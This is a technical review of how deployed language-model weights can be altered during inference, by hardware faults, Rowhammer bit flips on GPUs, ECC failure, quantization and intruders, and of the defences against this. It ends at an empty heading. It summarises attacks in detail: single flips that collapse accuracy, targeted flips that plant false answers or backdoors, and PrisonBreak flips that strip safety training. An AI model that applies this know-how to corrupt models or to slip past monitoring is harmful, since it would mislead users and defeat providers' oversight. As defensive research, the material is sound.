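# Integrity of AI Model Weights During Inference: Hardware Faults, Runtime Tampering and Verification

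## How a model is served and where its weights can change

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Inference is the process of running the trained model to produce answers. The serving stack is the software, firmware and hardware that load the model and answer requests. Before release, developers usually run pre-deployment evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Users are served later, from other machines that keep a copy of the weights in memory and may use that copy for weeks.

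A model's evaluation results apply to the answers users receive only if the server's copy of the model matches the one evaluators tested and the server computes with it correctly. Either condition can fail because memory chips produce errors, intruders break into servers, and providers compress models to save memory and time.

*AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Their main concern is poisoned training data, which corrupts a model before anyone tests it. Integrity during inference is narrower in that it covers only changes that occur between the developer's sound file and the user's answer. But it also includes changes that fit their definition badly. A stray particle can alter a weight by accident, and a provider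 that is authorized to compress its own model may end up serving something that nobody evaluated.

### Who or what can change a model

Some changes happen without an attacker. High-energy particles and ageing silicon can cause bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. They can also cause silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong value without reporting an error.

Attackers differ mostly in what access they have to the system. A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same physical machine or chip. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes a co-tenant with no special privileges or physical access, but with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's exact weights and structure. This knowledge is easy to get when the victim is serving a model that anyone can download. The attack relies on Rowhammer, a flaw in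 memory chips by which repeated access to one row can flip bits in nearby rows.

An intruder can enter the serving software through a bug, a stolen password or a compromised software package, and gains the same permissions as that software. The machine's operator, often a cloud company, controls the host it runs on. Someone with physical access can attach equipment to the server.

These positions matter because the company that owns a model often does not own the machines. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model's owner controls a rented virtual machine and its software, while the cloud company controls the servers, the wiring between chips and the network. They list co-tenants, a neighbouring customer's graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic) and people with physical access as threats. Their list shows who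 can get close to the weights, but it does not establish that each of them can alter one, because the paper is concerned with theft, and being able to read memory does not mean being able to write to it.

### From the file to the answer

The developer saves the tested model as one or more checkpoint files. Their total size is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of how the widely used serving software vLLM starts up, gives the example of a model with 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each, which takes about 3.6 gigabytes. At the same precision, 400 billion weights take 800 gigabytes.

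While the file sits in storage, anyone who can write to that storage can replace it. Banerjee and Aarne single out this "model swap", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with that model's weights. They worry less about cruder edits, such as random noise or weights set to zero, because developers log a model's error rate throughout training and would notice a sudden jump. That reasoning holds for the developer's own training runs, but a server that answers users does not ordinarily measure that error rate, so a crude edit there could go unnoticed until the answers became visibly bad.

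Next the server fetches the file and unpacks it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of cloud serving, lists the main parts of start-up as loading the software framework, initializing the model, downloading, deserialization (turning the file's bytes back into arrays of numbers) and copying in memory. Whoever controls the download source or the connection can substitute a different file, and an intruder on the server can interfere with the unpacking. Large models are also exposed because they run across several machines that constantly exchange data. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that all communication between these machines is insecure by default, and that whoever deploys the software must put them on an isolated network.

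Many providers then quantize the weights, storing each one with fewer bits, and they can do this as the model loads. According to vLLM's *Online Quantization* page, the software can convert most of a model's 16-bit weights to 8 bits during loading. AMD's *Online quantization guide* explains that the conversion happens in memory after the loader copies the weights, and that the checkpoint on disk stays unchanged. The weights used for inference therefore may not exist in any file. Rounding changes many of them without any attack, and a check of the file on disk would not detect the change.

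Weights pass through the host's ordinary memory on the way to the GPU, and a copy can stay there. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of this with a 16-gigabyte model. Once the machine had read the file, later starts took about 11 seconds whether the file was on a local disk or a network drive, because the operating system had kept its contents in memory. A restart may therefore never read the disk, so a bit flip in the retained copy could survive a restart meant to load clean weights. The experiment measured speed and did not test for this.

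The server then transfers the weights to GPU memory, where they stay. According to Jain and colleagues, it does this once at start-up, reads the weights again for every piece of text it processes, and never modifies them. Because normal operation never rewrites the weights, it doesn't repair them either, so a chance fault, a co-tenant using Rowhammer or an intruder with enough privileges could each leave a lasting change. The timing of a physical attack can also affect how long the damage lasts. *FATCAT* (2026), a study of deliberately induced faults in a robot's computer, found that a disturbance during one inference spoiled only that inference, while a fault introduced into the weights as they loaded persisted.

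The arithmetic of inference doesn't modify the weights, but the software around it can. vLLM has a function for updating the weights of a running server, intended for reinforcement learning, and another, off by default, for loading adapters (small add-on sets of weights). The guide notes that both can alter the model's behaviour and advises providers to keep such controls away from users. An intruder who reached them could change the model's behaviour without causing bit flips.

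Once the weights are in place, the server can take a prompt. *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes the serving framework as the layer between the web interface and the GPU's computing routines that admits and schedules requests, manages memory and handles output. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), a study of how faults spread through inference, describes how a request is processed. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill stage, the model processes all the prompt's tokens and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each new token back in.

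The intermediate numbers a model computes are called activations. In each layer, the model computes queries Q, keys K and values V from the tokens and combines them as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of each query or key. Each token therefore draws more on earlier tokens whose keys better match its query. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server saves them in GPU memory as the KV cache and reuses them at every step.

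Faults in activations usually fade sooner than faults in weights. A wrong activation affects a single pass through the model, and the damage may end there if the next token is unchanged, whereas a wrong weight affects every later pass. Huang and colleagues flipped single bits during prefill while three models wrote short programs. Average accuracy was 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with a flip in an activation and 38.23% with a flip in a weight. A corrupted entry in the KV cache falls between the two, because it stays for the rest of the conversation. *Vesta* (2026) explains that servers increasingly reuse the cache across requests that begin with the same text, so a corrupted entry could affect several users until the server discards it.

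Finally, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one, either the highest-scoring token or a random draw weighted by the scores. Software then turns the chosen tokens back into text. An intruder who controls either step can change the answer without changing any weights, so even a perfect check of the weights would not prove that the user got the model's own answer.

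### How a number is stored, and what one bit can do

How much harm a bit flip does depends heavily on which bit it is. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and seven fraction bits m. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting such numbers in memory, give the value as

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary number between 1 and 2. Take 0.75, which is 1.5 × 2^−1. Its exponent field holds 126, and its fraction field holds the half in 1.5.

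| Change | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01111110 | 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01111110 | 1000000 | −0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01111110 | 1000001 | about 0.754 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11111110 | 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

Ko and colleagues show that flipping a bit in the fraction changes a number by at most half its magnitude. But flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by 2^128. That bit is 0 for any value smaller than 2 in magnitude, and trained weights are mostly much smaller than that, so flipping it nearly always increases the weight's magnitude.

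The format reserves an exponent field of all ones for infinity and for "not a number", an error value. Flipping the top exponent bit of any number from 1 up to, but not including, 2 produces that field. Lin and colleagues give 1.5 in the 32-bit format as their example and put the result at about 3.1 × 10^38, but under the format's rules it is "not a number". This matters in practice because an error value tends to spread and produce obvious nonsense, which makes it easier to notice.

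A bit flip causes a more limited error in an integer than in a floating-point number. In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 3 (00000011) into −125 (10000011). A quantized model multiplies each integer by a scale factor to recover the approximate weight. With a scale of 0.01, the weight would go from 0.03 to −1.25, a large but bounded error. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in quantized integers and worst from flips in bfloat16. The scale factors are a weak spot because many weights share each one. One of the 8-bit options in vLLM uses a single scale for a block of 128 by 128 weights, so damage to that scale would distort 16,384 weights.

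### Checking at load time and serving for weeks

The natural time to check a model is when it loads. For example, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) builds a check of the model file into the loading routine of PyTorch, a common AI framework. Such a check can catch a swapped file or a corrupted download, but it cannot catch anything that happens after loading, which is when nearly all of a model's time in use occurs.

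*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed around this gap. Hardware keeps moving weights, activations and KV caches through memory during inference, and an attacker can modify data after it passes its load-time check but before the processor uses it. System software has the same problem. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running models on phones, assumes that a start-up check protects the operating system's initial kernel, but that an attacker may later compromise the kernel and write to arbitrary memory.

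How long the gap lasts depends on how often the provider reloads the model. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists the usual occasions: loading a model on demand, updating its weights, changing the configuration and recovering from a crash. A popular model with no updates or crashes could run on the same copy for a long time. One remedy is to reload it on a schedule. *InstantInfer* measured start-up times of around 50 seconds for models under 10 billion weights and around 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. Even at 300 seconds, a daily reload would take only about a third of one percent of a server's time. But it would still leave a window of up to a day, and it helps only if the server goes back to a clean source and checks it again.

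### Integrity is not secrecy

Much of the work on protecting weights is about theft. Secrecy means that nobody has stolen the weights, and integrity means that nobody and nothing has changed them. Either can fail without the other, since a theft doesn't change the original server's answers and an attacker can tamper with a model without stealing it.

Designs often protect either secrecy or integrity, but not both. Jain and colleagues scatter the weights around GPU memory so that a thief who captures its contents cannot easily reassemble the model, but this does not detect a flipped bit. Qi and colleagues detect changes and state that they do not provide secrecy. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) hides users' prompts from a cloud company that it assumes to be "honest-but-curious", meaning that the company would like to read the data but runs the model faithfully. It therefore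 assumes the faithful execution that an integrity check would need to verify. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting stored and transmitted weights for both secrecy and integrity, but a GPU has to compute on the decrypted weights, so that protection ends when inference begins.

Work on integrity often uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Anyone who knows the hash of the tested file can compute the hash of another copy and check whether the two match.

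A digital signature is a value that the developer computes from a file's hash with a secret key, and that others can check with the matching public key. It ties the hash to the developer, so an attacker who swaps the file cannot just supply a matching hash.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which firmware, code or data it has loaded.

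*RealmEye* (2026) describes a drawback of isolating a model from the machine's operator. An intruder who gets into the software inside the isolated environment can tamper with the model's results, and the operator's security tools can't see the intruder because the isolation blocks them too.

Evidence on how weights can change during serving comes from several sources. Some researchers simulate bit flips in software and measure the effect on a model, while others cause flips in real memory chips. Companies publish records of hardware errors and of faults in live services, and security researchers report vulnerabilities in serving software and host machines. Quantization experiments compare a compressed model with its original. Other studies build and attack methods for checking the weights, the hardware or the model's answers.

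## Simulated bit flips: how small a change can alter a model

Much of the evidence on how bit flips change a language model comes from experiments that simulate the flips in software. A researcher takes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), changes chosen bits in a copy of the weights, runs the damaged copy on test questions and compares its score with the original's. Because the researcher has white-box access and can undo every change, they can easily test many flips. These experiments measure how much harm a flip would do, but not how hard it would be to cause that flip on a working server.

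The studies mostly measure harm in two ways. One is accuracy on a test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing among the four options earns 25%. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, count anything above 100 as a catastrophic failure. The undamaged models whose scores they list range from about 5 to 25.

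### From image classifiers to language models

In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published *Bit-Flip Attack*, a study of image classifiers whose approach later studies followed. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that the 2019 attack flipped 13 bits in ResNet-18, a network with roughly ten million weights, and reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

A single flipped bit can ruin a language model's accuracy, although these models are hundreds of times larger and many researchers expected their redundancy to protect them. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found more than 70 bits in the small model Qwen-1.8B that could each push it below chance alone. An earlier search using a different method had missed these bits, and the 500 sign bits it flipped left the model at 94% accuracy on a sentiment test, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model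 is robust.

The table shows typical results from three studies.

| Study | Model and format | Test | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* | Qwen3-14B, bfloat16 | MMLU | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit | MMLU | 1 | 69% | 0% |
| *Ghosting Your LLM* | Llama-3-8B, 8-bit | MMLU | 1 | 61.5% | 23.1% |
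| *Ghosting Your LLM* | Qwen3-8B, 8-bit | MMLU | 6 | 72.7% | 26.6% |
| *Maximal Brain Damage* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Mathematics | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| *Maximal Brain Damage* | Nemotron Nano 8B | Mathematics | 17 | 94% | 0% |

The final scores differ partly because the researchers marked answers differently. Guo and colleagues required the output to match the right answer exactly, so a model that produced gibberish scored 0%. In *Ghosting Your LLM*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted whichever listed option the model rated most likely as its answer, so even a ruined model scored about as well as guessing. A fall to 0% under the first method can therefore reflect the same damage as a fall to 23% under the second.

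*SBFA* covers seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. A single bit flip was enough to ruin the model in every bfloat16 test, and in 11 of 14 tests where the researchers could alter only 8-bit integers. They scored each damaged model on 100 questions and reported the best of three runs. The small number of questions hardly matters when a model scores zero, but reporting the best run matters more because it shows what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than what a typical attempt would. Larger models were no safer. The researchers found 40 bits in Qwen3-14B that could each ruin its MMLU score, compared with 15 in Qwen3-4B.

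Almalky and colleagues tested five models and needed between one and six bit flips to damage each one. The same flips reduced performance on all eight benchmarks they tried, so the harm was not limited to one kind of question.

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped only sign bits in their main experiments. Their most striking case involved two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The flips were in different experts, but the damage spread beyond the tokens that passed through those experts. Galil and colleagues suggest that this happens because a damaged expert corrupts the model's representation of part of the text, which later tokens then draw on through attention. In a related run with an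 exponent flip, the answer was gibberish from its first token, although the first several tokens did not pass through the damaged expert.

### Chosen flips and random flips

Random flips usually do much less damage. Nemotron Nano still scored 92% after 100 random sign flips. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 70% after 27 flips, but that is only four fewer correct answers than the undamaged model gave on a 50-question test, so the drop could be chance. Almalky and colleagues flipped random bits in an 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B for up to 100 rounds without raising its perplexity.

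The damage from a bit flip depends heavily on the number format. Galil and colleagues found that one random flip of a top exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%. A random flip in a bfloat16 weight hits that bit one time in sixteen, while 8-bit integers have no exponent bits. The reassuring results for random flips, which come from sign bits and integers, therefore do not apply to every bit of a bfloat16 model.

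Even in 8-bit models, random flips sometimes cause severe failure. Liu and Chen gave every bit in the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small older model, a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Of 500 trials, 26 ended with a perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. They also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models, whose failure rates ranged from 0.1% to 3.4%. Llama-2-7B had about 15.5 million flips in each trial and failed only once.

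The researchers traced some of the failures and found that a single flip could reproduce the collapse. In Llama-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. The number of flips in a failed trial is therefore weak evidence of the cause, since nearly all of them may have been harmless.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how rare the dangerous bits are. If a model has c bits that are each fatal alone, and every bit flips with probability p, the chance of failure is

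1 − (1 − p)^c

For OPT-125M, p is 0.0003 and the observed failure rate is 0.052, which gives a c of about 180 fatal bits among about 680 million. A single random flip would therefore have about a one in four million chance of hitting a fatal bit. The estimate assumes that every failure came from one fatal bit, which Liu and Chen confirmed only in the cases they traced. They also used a flip rate meant as a stress test, not as an estimate of fault rates on real machines. Still, the estimate explains how a model can survive millions of random flips but fail after one chosen flip.

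### Collapse, fluent errors and targeted changes

Most of the results so far are collapses, in which the model stops producing useful text. After two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept repeating "I'm going to help you with the solution". Users would notice this at once, and a simple automatic check would detect it by scanning for repeated text or regularly testing the model on a few questions with known answers.

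Guo and colleagues call their single flip "sneaky" because the damaged weight stays within the normal range for its layer. A scan for abnormally large weights would miss it, but anyone reading the output would notice the damage. The same three researchers later described the output of such attacks as nonsensical and easy for users to detect (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026, in *TFL*).

A model that writes fluently but gives wrong answers is harder to catch. *TFL* describes an attack called SilentStriker, published in 2025, that makes a model perform badly while its language stays natural. A filter for gibberish would miss this attack. Regular test questions would reveal it if accuracy fell far enough, but the provider would learn little from ordinary traffic because it usually doesn't know the right answers to users' questions.

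Targeted changes are even harder to notice. In *TFL*, the attacker chooses certain questions and the false answers the model should give, and tries to leave its other answers unchanged. In one example, the damaged model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but answers related questions correctly. Guo and colleagues report success with fewer than 50 flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, using tests of reading, mathematics and trivia. They report much less damage to unrelated answers than earlier attacks caused, though there was sometimes still some. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss such a change unless it included one of the targeted questions.

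This precision seems to require more flips. *SBFA* needed one flip to ruin a model, while *TFL* allows up to 50 to change chosen answers, and an attacker would have to place all of them correctly. PrisonBreak, an attack that makes models comply with harmful requests, needed fewer than 25. However, Almalky and colleagues made Llama-2-7B choose option A on 90% of questions with one flip, up from 20%, though Mistral-7B took ten flips to reach 70%. They guided the search with ten questions from the test itself, so this is weak evidence about other questions. Counting a model's answers would also easily reveal that it nearly always chose A.

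In mixture-of-experts models, a router assigns tokens to experts. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the router, and many answers ran on until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. They call this "infinite" generation. A customer who pays by the token would pay for the excess.

On a news-classification test, the larger of the study's two sets of flips made Mixtral's answers about 2,500% longer on average, while accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80.0%. The percentage is so large partly because correct answers on this test are short. For example, a 10-token answer that runs to the limit grows by 10,140%. The study's best-known figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand rather than from flipping bits.

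The flips sometimes damaged the answers too. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on the same test fell from 81% to 38% with the smaller set of flips and to 16% with the larger one, and on other tests its output broke down completely. A provider that tracked only accuracy could miss the change in Mixtral, but counting tokens per answer would reveal it immediately. Limiting answer length reduces the cost of each request. Software that detects loops can cut them short, although Lin and colleagues warn that legitimate repetitive answers also trigger it.

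### What average accuracy hides

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, looked at the answers themselves as well as the scores. They took 64 bits from each of five published search methods and flipped them one at a time in three language models. They measured harm as the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = 1 − (accuracy after the flip ÷ accuracy before it)

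Many of the bits selected as dangerous had little effect when flipped alone. The drop was below 0.1 for 235 of the 320 selections in Llama-2-7B, 197 in Mistral-7B and 315 in Gemma-2-2B. The earlier studies mostly reported the most harmful flips found, which makes the typical selected bit seem more harmful than it is.

Some flips that lowered accuracy only slightly still skewed the model's answers. Of the 64 flips that one method selected in Llama-2-7B, at least 14 reduced accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model give the same answer more than half the time. That answer was usually "A".

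An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with each of four letters correct 250 times, and the undamaged model gets 470 right. After a bit flip, the model answers "A" 550 times. It could still get 240 of the "A" questions and 190 of the others right. Accuracy would then fall only from 47% to 43%, even though the model answers "A" to more than half the questions.

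Average accuracy can also understate severe damage. Of 64 bit flips selected by another method, 61 pushed Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 1,000, but only one halved the model's accuracy. The likely reason is that the undamaged model scored only 47.1%. Guessing would still score about 25%, a relative drop of 47% (1 − 25/47.1), so a model that had lost all its knowledge would appear to have kept about half its ability. For 60 of the 64 flips, the damaged model's preferred first token was not one of the four answer letters on at least 90% of the questions.

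Counting repeated answers also misses some damaging flips. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 of 64 flips from one method cut accuracy by at least half without any single answer becoming dominant. A provider using test questions to detect bit flips would do better to record both the score and the spread of answers and compare them with the undamaged model's.

### Defences tested in simulation

Researchers also test defences by damaging a protected model in software and measuring what happens. The defence in *Rotated Robustness* is based on the way activations scale errors in the weights. If a damaged weight is off by ΔW, its contribution to the layer's output is off by x × ΔW, where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. A few activations are far larger than the rest. In one layer of OPT-125M, Liu and Chen measured one at about 6, while its neighbours mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so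 the same damage could cause an output error 30 times as large there.

Their defence spreads large activations out. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q, chosen so that QQᵀ = I, and applies the reverse operation to the weights W in advance:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The result is the same apart from rounding. But complete mixing turns a single large activation x into d contributions of size x/√d, where d is the number of activations being mixed. If d is 4,096, each contribution is one sixty-fourth of the original.

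Without protection, all eight models that Liu and Chen tested exceeded a perplexity of 100 after between 2 and 18 chosen flips. With protection, six of the eight stayed below that threshold through all 100 flips, and the other two stayed below it for 79 and 99 flips. Four protected models also had no failures in 1,000 random trials each. This is weak evidence by itself for three of them, because their unprotected versions had failed only once or twice, but the drop from 34 failures to none for Qwen2.5-7B is convincing. A general-purpose rotation that engineers use to improve quantization did about as well on the larger models, so much of the benefit seems to come from rotation itself rather than from this particular design.

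The defence increased storage by less than 0.6% on the four models where Liu and Chen measured its overhead. It slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% and answer generation by 0.5% to 9.8%.

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the defence, but only narrowly. They took one known fatal flip in each of three models and counted how many bits an attacker would have to change to recreate the same error in the protected version: 1,906, 6,133 and 12,197. Against a checksum-based defence, the same test required only two changes. As they acknowledge, these counts do not rule out an attack that causes a different error with fewer changes. The attacker in their tests also could not alter the quantization scale factors, the normalization weights or the defence's own stored data, all of which a real intruder might reach.

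*BitFlipScope*, by Karamat and colleagues, describes software that tries to repair a model after a bit flip has damaged it. The software slightly strengthens and weakens each of the model's blocks (groups of layers) in turn and measures how the model's errors change. A damaged block reacts abnormally, and the software switches it off. With Llama 3.2 3B, a flip cut MMLU accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the damaged block brought it back to 51%. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

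The search took 256 runs of the model over a set of test questions, though the researchers estimate that 64 would be enough. With a clean copy to compare against, the software could find the exact damaged weights and restore full accuracy. A provider could instead reload the clean copy, but Karamat and colleagues argue that moving a very large model is slow and that saved copies can be corrupt too.

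The experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the method. They also used flips that nearly destroyed the model, which gave the search a strong signal. A targeted change like those in *TFL* would barely affect average error on unrelated questions, so this search might well miss it.

Galil and colleagues tried protecting only the most sensitive weights. They assumed perfect protection for about 1% of the weights in four image classifiers and ran the 2019 attack with up to ten flips. This reduced ResNet-50's average loss of accuracy from 93.9% to 1.3%. They write that this level of protection nullified the attack on every model, but in their results MobileNet-V2's accuracy still fell by 44%. They did not report the same test on language models or against an attacker who knew which weights were protected.

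### What the simulations leave out

A researcher can flip any bit in a simulation, but an attacker has much less control over real memory. Liu and Chen note that Rowhammer can produce only sparse flips in certain places, and Galil and colleagues accept that their attack may be weaker when an intruder can alter only part of a model. Wang and colleagues leave physical flips out of their study, and Lin and colleagues did not carry out their attack on real hardware. Other researchers have flipped bits in real GPU memory, as in GPUHammer, but that does not show that an attacker could reach the particular bits these simulations used. But an attacker does not need one specific bit if many would work. *SBFA* found more than 70 such bits in Qwen-1.8B, which improves the odds that at least one sits in a vulnerable memory cell.

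The models are also smaller than many in commercial use. Most have between 125 million and 14 billion weights, and the largest in the bit-flip tests, Mixtral, has about 47 billion. Within that range, larger models were not clearly more resistant to bit flips. It is still an open question whether this holds for models with hundreds of billions of weights, and the answer could depend on how developers design and quantize them.

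Finally, the researchers knew the weights, as an attacker on an unmodified open-weight model would, but the developers of many leading models keep theirs secret. Secrecy may offer less protection when a company builds on a public model. Wang and colleagues took the positions of harmful bits in the three language models and flipped the bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models, without searching the new models. Vision-language models add image input to a language model, and further training may have changed the weights. Each of the 64 selections one method made from Llama-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in all three vision-language models built on it.

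## Bit flips produced in real memory chips

Researchers who flip bits in real memory chips mostly use Rowhammer, which can change memory without permission to write to it. They first used it against models in a computer's main memory, and since 2025 they have used it against GPU memory.

### How Rowhammer works

Both kinds of memory are DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows lose charge slightly faster. If a program activates one row often enough, a cell in the next row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never accesses that neighbouring row, so the rules that stop one program from writing to another's memory don't prevent the flip.

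All DRAM cells leak charge, so the hardware regularly refreshes every row to restore it. Rowhammer works only if enough disturbance builds up between two refreshes. Manufacturers therefore added a defence called target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that are activated unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have learned to overwhelm this tracking. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that a 2020 attack called TRRespass brought bit flips back on roughly 30% of modern modules of DDR4, a common type of main memory. A newer defence, per-row activation counting, keeps a count for every row.

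Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. Hu and colleagues list the lowest number of row activations known to flip a bit as about 139,000 in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the later DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, which is common in phones.

### How error correction can fail

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a bit flip when it reads the data, but it doesn't prevent the flip. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two.

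The simplest code that can do this stores each bit four times. Only 0000 and 1111 are valid, and the hardware treats any other value as the result of the fewest possible bit flips. The table shows what happens to a stored 1.

| Bits flipped | Pattern read | Response | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | None | 1 |
| 1 | 1110 | Changes the 0 back to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | Reports an error it cannot correct | None |
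| 3 | 1000 | Changes the remaining 1 to 0 | 0, which is wrong |

After three flips, the pattern is one change away from 0000 and three changes away from 1111. The hardware flips a fourth bit to produce 0000, the closer pattern. This silently corrupts the data, and the error log wrongly records a successful correction.

Real codes need far fewer extra bits, but they fail in the same way. NVIDIA has not disclosed the design its workstation GPUs use, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from a card's behaviour that they store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Detecting every double flip in 16 bytes takes at least nine check bits, one more than a byte holds, so either the real design differs somewhat or a few double flips also go undetected. Three flips can cause this failure only if they all fall within the same 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights.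 That is very unlikely when flips are rare and scattered.

On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow inference by up to 10%. Many users leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### Attacks on ordinary memory

Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first detailed study of Rowhammer in 2014, using DDR3 memory. Other researchers later used the flaw to take control of computers, escape from restricted programs and recover secret keys.

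Researchers later used bit flips to attack neural networks. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan used a chain of chosen flips to degrade a network's accuracy. In 2025, Xiang Li and colleagues published ONEFLIP, which needed only one flip to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

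Both attacks targeted models in the main processor's memory (main memory). A large language model usually runs from GPU memory, although its weights pass through main memory first. Servers commonly use error-correcting code (ECC) in main memory, but researchers have defeated it on DDR3 and DDR4 modules.

### The first bit flips in GPU memory

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU in *GPUHammer*. They tested an A6000, which uses GDDR6 graphics memory, and found eight bit flips across four of the card's memory banks (separately operated blocks of memory). The attacker must be able to run a program on the GPU but needs no special privileges. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker is a co-tenant who takes turns with the victim on the same card.

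A single bit flip in each of five image classifiers reduced its accuracy to below 1%. One model fell from 80% to 0.1%, the score expected from guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Each flip changed the top exponent bit of a weight stored in the 16-bit format FP16. FP16 has five exponent bits, so this flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, which leaves it finite but far too large. In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip would multiply it by 2^128.

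Eight flips in four banks equals 16 per gigabyte, or about one vulnerable cell for every 540 million bits. If an attacker needed to change one particular bit of a model and left its location to chance, the odds of it being in a vulnerable cell would be about one in 540 million. Lin and colleagues got around this by influencing where the victim's data went in memory. The attack therefore depends on how the server's software assigns memory, as well as on the chip.

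The flips were all isolated single bits, so ECC would have corrected them. The researchers had turned it off.

### Comparing simulation with hardware

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack both in simulation and on a real GPU, which helps show how much real hardware restricts an attacker. It looked for bit flips that would undo a model's safety training, so that the model would comply with requests it had learned to refuse. In simulation, between 5 and 25 flips achieved success rates of 80% to 98% on ten open-weight models. On an A6000 GPU, the success rates were 69% to 91% on five models.

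The two ranges are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of models and the attacks were constrained differently. In simulation, the search could select any bit. On the real card, it was limited to two vulnerable memory locations, so the researchers adapted the search to them. A fair test of how much the hardware constrains an attacker would compare the same five models under both conditions, with the same limit on the number of flips.

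Still, two usable locations were enough, which fits the idea that an attacker does not need one specific bit if many would work.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the model's weights, shared the GPU with the victim and faced no ECC. The server also had to use a particular memory manager and move idle customers' data out of GPU memory and back. Knowing the exact weights may matter less than it seems, since Coalson and colleagues found that flips chosen for one model also worked on others with the same design and initial training.

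Finding the bits takes much longer than a typical accuracy test. The researchers estimated that a simple search for 25 bits in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights would take about 177 days on one GPU, and they cut the time to about nine days. An attacker can run the search in advance on their own copy of the model.

The altered models remained almost as capable as before, so a provider that tested only general ability could easily miss the change. To detect it, the provider would also have to send the running model requests that the model should refuse.

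### From one flip to control of the machine

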